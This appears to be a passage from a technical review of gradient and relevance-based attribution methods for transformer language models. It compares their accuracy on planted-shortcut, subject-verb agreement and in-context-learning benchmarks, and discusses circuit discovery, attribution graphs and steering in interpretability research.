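Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. BERT and a BiLSTM averaged more than 99.9% accuracy on new texts whose labels all followed a shortcut. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, so the other words in these texts did not help predict the labels. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions.

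The score is precision, the share of planted tokens among the one or two tokens that a method ranks highest. These are the results on SST-2, with logits as the target output:

| Method | BiLSTM, one token | BiLSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
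| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT but the worst for the BiLSTM with an ordered pair, where it found about one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. A method that succeeded on an easy cue could also fail on a harder one. On IMDB reviews with the BiLSTM, Gradient×Input found the single token every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the token counted only if another was present.

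The settings of IG mattered about as much as the choice of method. These are its results for BERT:

| Baseline and target output | SST-2, one token | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, logit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Padding, logit | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Mask, logit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Mask, probability | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The mask baseline usually did best, as in Enguehard's tests, but no setting matched the plain gradient norm.

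Explaining the probability instead of the logit made IG's results worse and made almost no difference to the other gradient methods. The probability's gradient is the logit's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p). For a plain gradient, this factor is the same for every token, so the ranking doesn't change. But IG averages gradients from many points, each with its own factor, so the average depends mostly on points where p is near 0.5, and hardly at all on the actual input if p is close to 0 or 1 there.

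Raising the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference except on SST-2 with a mask baseline and the probability as target, where precision on the token that needs a companion rose from 0.37 to 0.48. The probability may change sharply along a short stretch of the path in that setting, which 100 points can miss.

Some researchers score each token by averaging the entries of its gradient without taking absolute values. In BERT this gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each summed embedding. Adding the same amount to every entry of the embedding therefore doesn't change the output, so the entries of each token's gradient must add up to zero. Any differences between the tokens' averages are just rounding errors. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used this average, and found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

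The ground truth here is better than in a deletion test, but the cues are unusually clean. A planted token decides the label alone, whereas a real CV screener might give the applicant's name a small weight among many other influences. Bastings and colleagues also report a single training run for each result. Embedding spread may also have helped the gradient norm find the planted tokens. In BERT, a token's gradient norm depends partly on the spread of its embedding, and newly added tokens could easily have an unusual spread. Randomising the layers above the embeddings would show whether the planted tokens still came first.

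### Cues from grammar

Subject-verb agreement provides a naturally occurring cue. To test cue nouns against attractors, Ding and Koehn replaced the model's last layer with a small singular-or-plural classifier, so that the attribution would concern only number. On newspaper sentences that a transformer got right, the dot product with plain gradients passed this test only half a percentage point more often than random scores.

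They also tested wrong predictions, where the misleading noun should score highest. The transformer chose the wrong grammatical number in 41% of their template sentences. SmoothGrad passed on 92.0% of these wrong predictions and 87.9% of the correct ones, so it was not simply finding the grammatically right noun. However, the test compares nouns only with each other, so a method could pass even if it gave its highest score to a comma.

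*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses a stricter version of the test, which compares the subject's attribution with that of every other token in the input. The test uses about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences, and a parser identifies each verb's subject. One to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number stand between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". GPT-2 and Llama receive only the text before the verb, while BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked.

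The target output is the logit difference between the verb form that the model prefers and the other form, so the attribution concerns only number. The researchers scored only sentences where the model preferred the correct form. Their main metric is the share of sentences in which part of the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
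|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

LRP here treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. Random scores do worse on BERT because its inputs are longer, averaging 30 tokens, compared with 11 for the decoders.

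ALTI-Logit uses the fact that the residual stream's final vector at the last position is the sum of that position's embedding and the outputs of all the blocks. The logit difference therefore splits into one part per block if the last normalisation's divisor is treated as a constant. ALTI-Logit divides each attention block's part among the positions the block read from, holding the attention weights constant. It then traces those positions back to the input by multiplying contribution matrices across layers, much as rollout does with attention weights. It does not divide the feed-forward blocks' parts among tokens, so if the logit difference is 5 and those blocks supply 2 of it, the token scores add up to 3.

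### A different winner for each model family

AttnLRP does far better than the other methods on the Llama models. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit is best and AttnLRP is third. The gradient norm ties with AttnLRP on BERT-base but is barely better than random scores on Llama-3.2-1B. Its excellent results on BERT, in this test and with planted shortcuts, are therefore not a good reason to use it to study number agreement in Llama.

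The researchers say they can't yet explain these differences, since the model families share most of their components. One possible cause is the gated feed-forward block, which Llama has and the other two lack. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, changing the rule for gates accounted for about half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP. But AttnLRP also beats LRP by nine points on BERT, which has no gates. For the gradient norm, the cause could be decoders' bias towards the last token. Comparing the scores with distance from the end would test this.

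The choice of metric also matters. LRP and ALTI-Logit tie on the top-two rate for Llama-3.2-1B but differ in mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the subject comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third, and so on. The mean is 0.814 for AttnLRP, 0.623 for ALTI-Logit and 0.533 for LRP. Together with the top-two rates, these means imply that AttnLRP put the subject first in 67% to 74% of sentences and LRP in only 17% to 38%. In the example heat maps, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the marker at the start of the text, which would leave only one of the top two places for the subject.

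Another metric is the share of the total positive score that falls on the subject. This share is 39% for AttnLRP on Llama-3.2-1B and 13% for random scores, so even the best method assigns most of the positive score to other tokens.

The last metric counts a token as correct if it is the subject and has a positive score, or if it is any other token and has a zero or negative score. Most of the methods did worse than random scores on this metric. The researchers reject its assumption that only the subject should have a positive score, since a word such as "these" can also properly support a plural verb.

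Mistakes in the answer key can also change the results. An earlier benchmark for ALTI-Logit took the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. The mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with that key and 0.81 with the corrected one.

### Whether the model used the subject

The agreement test assumes that a model which gets the verb right relied on the subject. Copying the grammatical number of the nearest noun before the verb would usually give the wrong answer, so the sentences rule out that alternative. But 67% of the correct verbs are plural, so a model could get that many right by always choosing the plural.

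Suppose that GPT-2 small, which is 91.9% accurate, either uses the subject and gets the verb right, or ignores the subject and prefers the plural. It would then use the subject in about 75% of sentences, and about 18% of its correct answers would be right only because the verb happened to be plural. For Llama-3.2-1B, which is 95.4% accurate, that share of correct answers would be about 10%. A faithful attribution would not be expected to pick out the subject in those sentences, so a method that always picked it out would get a perfect score on this benchmark while misrepresenting how the model reached those answers.

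This is only an illustration, because real models can also use other clues. An article or an earlier verb can reveal the subject's number, and BERT's input includes words after the gap, such as "teachers" in "are teachers". In Ding and Koehn's sentence about "the fact", every method pointed to some other singular noun, so the model may have chosen the right verb for another reason.

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that defaults can matter a lot. Its prompts contain ten or more worked examples, nearly all of which fit both of two rules, such as "pick the character in a fixed position" and "pick the character that differs from the rest". One example fits only the correct rule, so the task appears to be unsolvable without it.

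Without the decisive example, the remaining examples fit both rules. Gemma-2-2B then answered correctly 98.0% of the time when the position rule was right and 0.5% when the other rule was right, so it evidently preferred the position rule. Leave-one-out ranked the decisive example first in only 56% of prompts, because removing it changed little when it confirmed the rule the model already preferred. On a task where the model's preference was less one-sided, the figure was 92%.

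A similar check would improve the agreement benchmark. For each sentence, the researcher would change the subject's number, for example from "companies" to "company", and keep the sentence only if the more probable verb form changed too. This would take one extra model run per sentence and wouldn't require an attribution method. The benchmark could also include wrong predictions, as Ding and Koehn's does, so that an attribution method couldn't score best by always choosing the grammatical subject.

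### Longer prompts and generated answers

Ye and colleagues tested six decoders from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on each task. Leave-one-out usually did best, as expected when the task depends on a single example. Among the gradient methods, the simple norm tended to do best and IG did worst. This conflicts with the agreement test, where gradient norms were close to useless on Llama, so the results can't depend only on whether a model is an encoder or a decoder.

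Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, but they did as well or better as the prompt grew to 50 or 100 examples, even though success by chance became less likely. On some tasks, such as deciding whether the verb's form or the first word determined the answer, every method failed. Ye and colleagues suspect that IG does worse because the points on its path no longer correspond to the same task. For example, a point halfway between a zero baseline and the prompt may not express any rule.

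These tasks still have short answers with one known alternative. When a model generates a long answer, a researcher must first turn it into a target output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole generated sequence for its gradient baseline. It measures attribution to the supplied context and to the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. A sum of log-probabilities, like a sum of probabilities, gives little weight to tokens the model predicted with high probability, so the scores for a long answer may reflect its uncertain wording more than the facts it stated with high probability.

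Researchers also have to combine token scores into scores for larger units. Ye and colleagues add up the token scores within each example, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores between every pair of sentences. The choice between sum and average can reverse a benchmark's ranking of sentences even when the token scores stay the same. Suppose one sentence has 20 tokens, of which one scores 10 and the rest 0, and another has four tokens that score 1 each. The longer sentence ranks higher by sum (10 to 4) but lower by average (0.5 to 1).

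There are two ways to measure how a deletion affects a generated answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the original answer fixed and applies four tests of faithfulness to six models, but it uses only seven prompts, too few to rank attribution methods reliably. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model write a new answer and checks whether it still agrees with the old one, averaging over three random seeds. This needs no access to probabilities, but deletions had limited effect for all methods, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. If a prompt gives a famous person's birthplace and the model also learned it in training, deleting that sentence may not change the answer.

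Some benchmarks use other models to label the right tokens. Pramanik and colleagues assembled paragraphs, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed to answer each question. These labels show which tokens a reader needs but not which ones the tested model used, and the model may have already known the answers to the science questions.

Huang and Chan's corrected measures don't require knowing the right tokens. Huang and Chan compute the scores at every fifth generated token and average them, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one model that lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 on that model and raw attention averages 0.57. On the two datasets of generated text, Grad-ELLM trailed at least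 one simpler method on both models.

Invented facts would remove the problem of prior knowledge. If a prompt describes a person who doesn't exist, the model can learn the person's birthplace only from the prompt. The researcher can confirm this by changing the place and checking that the answer changes to match. The right tokens are then known for that part of the answer, as they are with a planted shortcut, but the model needs no special training.

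## Gradient attributions in alignment research

People who inspect language models for safety use gradient scores mostly to choose which parts of a model to study, edit or steer, and rarely just to produce a heat map of tokens. If a high score leads them to a part that doesn't matter, an experiment on that part will usually expose the mistake. But they may never test a part that does matter if its score is too low.

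### Integrated gradients between two prompts

Much of this work looks for circuits, which are small sets of components, with the connections between them, that are enough to produce some behaviour. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one attention head or feed-forward block to a later one through the residual stream. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and activation patching needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with the gradient estimate from attribution patching. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) added Integrated Gradients (IG) to EAP because the plain gradient can be near zero on an edge that matters.

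Their method, EAP-IG, needs a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one, such as "The key on the cabinet". For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σ_{s=1..m} ∇ᵥL(e′ + (s/m)(e − e′)),

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, e and e′ are the two prompts' token embeddings, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The loss is usually the target output with its sign reversed. With m = 1 the formula reduces to plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5 and found that circuits from any m above 2 reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

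The corrupted prompt is the baseline. It is real text, which is an advantage over a zero vector, but it limits which components the circuit can include. A component with the same output on both prompts gets a score of zero. With "keys" in one prompt and "key" in the other, this would exclude a component that only signals that a verb should come next.

EAP-IG scores also lack the completeness of ordinary IG. The embeddings move in a straight line from one prompt to the other, but a component's output may not. Suppose the embedding is a single number e that goes from 0 to 1, the component computes u = e³, and the target output is u². The output changes by 1. EAP-IG multiplies the change in u, which is 1, by the average of 2u along the path, which is 0.5, so it gives a score of 0.5. Moving u itself in a straight line would give the correct score of 1, and the plain gradient at e = 1 gives 2.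 A version by Marks and colleagues moves the activations in a straight line, but it takes longer because it has to treat the layers separately. Hanna and colleagues found that it worked about as well as their EAP-IG.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's edge scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the true effects measured by activation patching, and the correlation was always higher than for plain EAP. But plain EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately, and EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller. EAP-IG did better mainly among the 50 or so most important edges. Its Pearson correlation was still higher because that measure depends mostly on the few edges with large effects.

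To test a whole circuit, they kept its edges as they were and gave every other edge its value from the corrupted prompt. If the target output is b on the clean prompt, b′ on the corrupted one and c with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is

(c − b′) / (b − b′).

On subject–verb agreement, plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because they missed the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block. EAP-IG avoided this. On completing a sentence with the right name, circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. That gap appeared when the loss was a logit difference but not when EAP-IG used the KL divergence, so the choice of target output mattered here too.

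One of the six tasks, on gender bias, shows how a good faithfulness score can mislead an auditor. The clean prompts resemble "The nurse said that", and the target is the logit of the stereotyped pronoun minus the logit of the other. The corrupted prompts replace "nurse" with "man", or a stereotypically male job with "woman". The average difference is 0.88 on the clean prompts and −3.22 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85, the level the researchers aimed for, therefore has a difference of −3.22 + 0.85 × 4.10 = 0.27, which is less than a third of the bias. Most of the 4.10 range between the two averages comes from the model's correct use of "he" for a man and "she" for a woman.

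Researchers also use these circuits to decide where to change a model. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) selects circuits with EAP-IG before editing a model's stored knowledge, and gives saturation as the reason for not using plain gradients.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the structure of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The score of a component with activation n is

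(n_patch − n_original) · ρ,

where ρ is the factor that LRP would multiply by n_original to get the component's relevance. This takes no more runs of the model than attribution patching does.

RelP treats LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, which works well for patching. Suppose a patch changes a vector from (1, 1, −1, −1) to (−1, −1, 1, 1). Both have a standard deviation of 1, so the first entry of LayerNorm's output changes by −2, exactly as RelP predicts. The gradient predicts 0, because the change lies along the original vector, and LayerNorm's gradient is zero in that direction. Real patches are less extreme, but RelP's estimate for the LayerNorm step is nearly exact whenever the two vectors have similar standard deviations.

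The rule for activation functions doesn't have the same advantage. If the input to GELU falls from 1 to 0.5, its output falls by 0.50. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.54 and RelP predicts 0.42. RelP is less accurate here because its coefficient is exact when the input falls to zero, but not when it falls to its value on another prompt. For the same reason, conservation no longer guarantees that the scores add up to any particular total. The case for RelP therefore depends on how well it works in practice.

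Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task, making the second prompt in each pair by swapping the two people's roles. The table gives the Pearson correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching (AtP) and then for RelP.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
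| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |

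RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were usually small for attention outputs, where plain gradients already did well in most models. RelP did not use CP-LRP's constant-attention rule, so its backward pass still went through the attention softmax and could be affected by saturation there.

The results for Qwen2-7B are much worse than those for the other models. Its gated feed-forward blocks can't fully explain this, because Qwen2-0.5B and Gemma2-2B also have them. Qwen2-7B is the largest model in the table, so size may be the cause, but one model on one task isn't enough to tell. If size is the cause, we could infer little from the high correlations in small models about the models that auditors most want to understand.

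A second test used RelP to find circuits in Pythia-70M made of features from sparse autoencoders. These circuits were about as faithful as those from IG with 10 steps and took far less computation to find.

### Different methods, different circuits

EAP-IG and RelP both aim to approximate activation patching, so one would expect them to find similar circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared them on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of attention heads and feed-forward blocks with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

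The two methods' scores for the same prompt had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36. Changing the method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

Li and Subramani then set each circuit's activations to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing a random set of other components, matched in number and type. On most tasks, removing the circuit reduced accuracy more than removing the random set, but removing another task's circuit reduced it almost as much as removing the task's own. For EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. For RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which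 made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma models.

Circuits of individual neurons had the opposite problem, because they were specific to their tasks but varied between prompts. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task much more than removing another task's neurons. But typically only about 4% of the neurons selected for one prompt belonged to the task's shared circuit. An auditor who found such a circuit from a few prompts would have little reason to expect it to hold for the next one.

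### Layer-wise Target Propagation

EAP-IG and RelP need a second prompt, which auditors may not have. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, LTP, that doesn't need one. LTP starts with the target token's unembedding vector, the direction that raises that token's logit most. It carries this vector back through the layers, converting it at each position into the corresponding direction there. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction at the input, and LTP scores components in a similar way.

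In each attention head, LTP gives a weight of ½ to the path through the values and ¼ each to the paths through the queries and keys. In gated feed-forward blocks, it gives ½ to each factor. AttnLRP uses the same weights, and LTP also adopts AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. LTP's results on tokens are therefore best read as further evidence about AttnLRP's rules, although the main comparisons don't include AttnLRP itself.

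Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights used to divide relevance on a set of factual prompts. Token scores were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the values and their counterpart in the feed-forward blocks. Component scores were best when these received only about 20% and the queries, keys and gates received the rest. They kept the equal split for both purposes, which is a sensible default, but the result suggests that no single split is right for every use.

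On the name task, they also patched all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LTP's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the true effects, and 14 of the 20 heads that LTP scored highest were also among the 20 with the largest true effects. The Spearman correlation was 0.905 among the heads with real effects but only 0.39 over all heads, mostly because about 900 heads have negligible effects. The low overall figure therefore matters little to someone looking for the important heads.

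A simpler ranking did surprisingly well in another test, which removed or kept components in order of score. Ranking attention heads by the size of their activations uses neither a gradient nor a target output. On the name task it scored 92.9, against 86.9 for LTP and 84.4 for attribution patching. On the factual prompts LTP was well ahead, with 123.5 against 92.8. (Scores can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose the answer can raise its probability above the normal level.)

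LTP explains the logit of one token, and Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that it misses mechanisms that work by suppressing competing tokens. Explaining the difference between two tokens' logits would capture the suppression of one competitor, but the auditor would have to choose that competitor first.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which connect interpretable features inside a model. To build a graph, the researchers first train a replacement for the feed-forward blocks that approximates their outputs using features that are mostly inactive. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant at their values from the original run, much as CP-LRP does. They also add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

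Only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers now lie between one feature and the next. The input to feature t, before its own non-linear function, is

hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + constant,

where s runs over earlier features and the token embeddings, aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is its fixed effect on t. Each product aₛwₛₜ becomes an edge in the graph. This is Gradient×Input again, but here the function is linear, so there is no saturation and the edges account for the whole input. CP-LRP has to choose a rule for passing relevance through each activation function. An edge in an attribution graph stops at the feature, so it needs no such rule.

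However, the edges are exact only for the frozen replacement. Like CP-LRP, the graph omits why the model attended where it did. For the CV screener, it could connect an employment gap to the rating but wouldn't show that the applicant's name had directed attention there. Two replacements trained for the same model will also generally have different features and so give different graphs, a problem similar to LRP's violations of implementation invariance.

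Later work at Anthropic extends the graphs to attention scores. If the divisors are fixed, a query and a key are each a sum of contributions from features, so their dot product is a sum over pairs:

q · k = Σₛ Σₜ (contribution of s to q) · (contribution of t to k).

This can show that a feature for a person's name at one position and a feature for dates at another raised the attention score between the two positions. It explains the score before the softmax, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, so a large contribution may have made little difference to where the head attended.

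Anthropic's researchers check the graphs by intervening on the model. They weaken or strengthen a group of features and see whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. In one example, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is good evidence that the features matter outside the frozen version of the model, but it doesn't show that the graph contains everything that mattered.

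Li and Subramani found that circuits of larger components fail to be both consistent across prompts and specific to a task, and they report preliminary evidence that circuits of features have the same problem. Sparse autoencoders can also find apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights, so the interpretability of a feature is weak evidence that the model learned it.

### Choosing tokens for steering

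Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, which can change its behaviour without retraining. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses token attributions to compute this vector. It starts with 50 examples, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. It then applies IG to the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities to find the three tokens that most favour each answer.

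They replace the first three tokens with the baseline and record how the vector at the last position changes in every layer. They do the same for the other three. They then use principal component analysis to find the main direction of change over the 50 examples, v⁺ for the first group and v⁻ for the second. The steering vector is v⁺ − v⁻. During generation, they add a multiple of it to the activations in each layer and rescale the result to the activations' original length.

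They also tried other ways of choosing the tokens. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and faithfulness to a supplied text (FaithEval).

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 |
| Random choice | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 |
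| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 |

Random tokens produced about a third of IG's improvement on TruthfulQA and Toxigen. Without this control, all of the improvement might have been credited to finding the right tokens. (The paper's main results list the unsteered model at 51.19 on Toxigen, which would make both gains there smaller.) IG still beat random choice by 8.9 points on TruthfulQA, so the attributions evidently carried useful information. Gradient×Input would have been a fairer baseline than the plain gradient, because it also measures contribution.

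Nguyen and colleagues also varied the target output. Explaining one answer at a time, instead of the difference between two, lowered the TruthfulQA result from 47.37 to 45.29. They did not compare baselines, though they acknowledge that the baseline can affect attribution quality. They used only five points on the IG path for this model, which is probably too few for accurate totals. They also mistakenly say that plain gradients lack implementation invariance, and give this as one of their reasons for preferring IG. A gradient depends only on the function, so it is implementation invariant.

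Steering can work even if the attributions are poor explanations. The vector summarises how activations shift when some tokens are removed, and even randomly chosen tokens produce a vector that helps. In a more direct test in the same paper, removing tokens with negative scores made the model favour the preferred answer more, and removing tokens with positive scores made it favour that answer less. This supports the signs of the scores for groups of tokens, but not the exact size of each score.

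### Attributing answers to written reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an auditor may want to know which step determined the answer. Two 2025 papers, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score this reasoning as well as the prompt. The second paper's graphs connect sentences, while Anthropic's connect features.

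A graph of sentences can recover the prompt's indirect effects through earlier generated text, while a single derivative leaves those effects out. Suppose the answer's scores assign 0.2 to the prompt and 0.8 to a reasoning step, and the step's scores assign everything to the prompt. Adding the prompt's direct and indirect contributions gives it a total score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1. This calculation treats the scores as fixed proportions that can be multiplied, as attention rollout does, and any errors in the individual scores carry over to the total.

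A high score for a step also doesn't show that the answer depended on it. If the last step reads "so the total is 12", the model can copy 12 from there, and a gradient attribution may well give that step a high score even if the model would have answered 12 without it. A researcher could test this by changing the number in the step and letting the model continue. If the model still answers 12, the step was not decisive. For an earlier step, the result also depends on whether the researcher keeps the later steps or has the model rewrite them, since they may repeat the original number.

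Because an untrained model can't write a sensible chain of reasoning, researchers could run the trained model's text through a randomised copy and compute the same scores. If the final steps again scored highest, their high scores in the trained model might come from their position near the answer.

### Whether intervention can replace randomisation tests

None of the experiments on EAP-IG, RelP, LTP and GrAInS described above used a model with randomised weights. They relied on interventions and, less often, on varying the baselines and target outputs.

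| Method | Baseline | Target output | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | One kind of corrupted prompt per task | Task measure and KL divergence | Patching edges and testing whole circuits |
| RelP | One kind of second prompt per task | One per task | Patching components and testing whole circuits |
| LTP | No second prompt | Logit of one token | Patching heads, zeroing tokens and components |
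| GrAInS | Zero or mask, not compared | Difference between two answers, or one answer | Removing tokens, steering |

There is a good argument that these methods don't need a randomisation test. Such a test indirectly checks whether the scores depend on what the model learned. Activation patching measures the effects that the scores are meant to estimate, in the model the researcher is studying. A method that ignored the weights would be unlikely to closely match the effects of 1,024 attention heads. Testing on a randomised network would add little, since a good method should predict the effects of interventions on that network too.

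The argument works best when researchers patch every component, as Jantsch and colleagues did with the heads. This is usually impractical in larger searches, so researchers patch only the components that the attribution ranked highest and miss false negatives, such as those from saturated attention.

Patching a random sample of the remaining components would help. If a researcher patches 300 of them and none has a large effect, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the rest do. This is reassuring for a few thousand components, but much less so for a model like Chinchilla. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion activations to patch there on one long prompt, one for each neuron at each position, so up to 27 million could still have large effects.

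Gradient estimates can also agree with patching simply because both depend on how much a component's activation changes between the two prompts. A component that barely changes will score near zero on both measures, however bad the gradient is. Comparing the estimates with a ranking by the size of the change alone would show how much the gradient adds. Ranking heads by activation size worked well on the name task, which suggests that this baseline could be hard to beat.

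Interventions also do not show whether a component is specific to the task. Li and Subramani's circuits passed the usual test, since removing them hurt performance more than removing random components. Only the comparison with other tasks showed that much of the damage was general.

The same paper contains something close to a randomised-weight control. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining and measured how often the same components recurred across a task's prompts. This consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, while the model's accuracy stayed around chance for most of training. A circuit can therefore recur reliably in a model that can't yet do the task. Measuring the untrained model as well would show how much of the consistency comes from the architecture alone.

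The control a researcher needs depends on the claim. Patching is enough to show that a particular head affects a particular prediction. To claim that the head belongs to a mechanism the model learned for judging CVs, the researcher should also run tests on other tasks and on a model that never learned to judge CVs.
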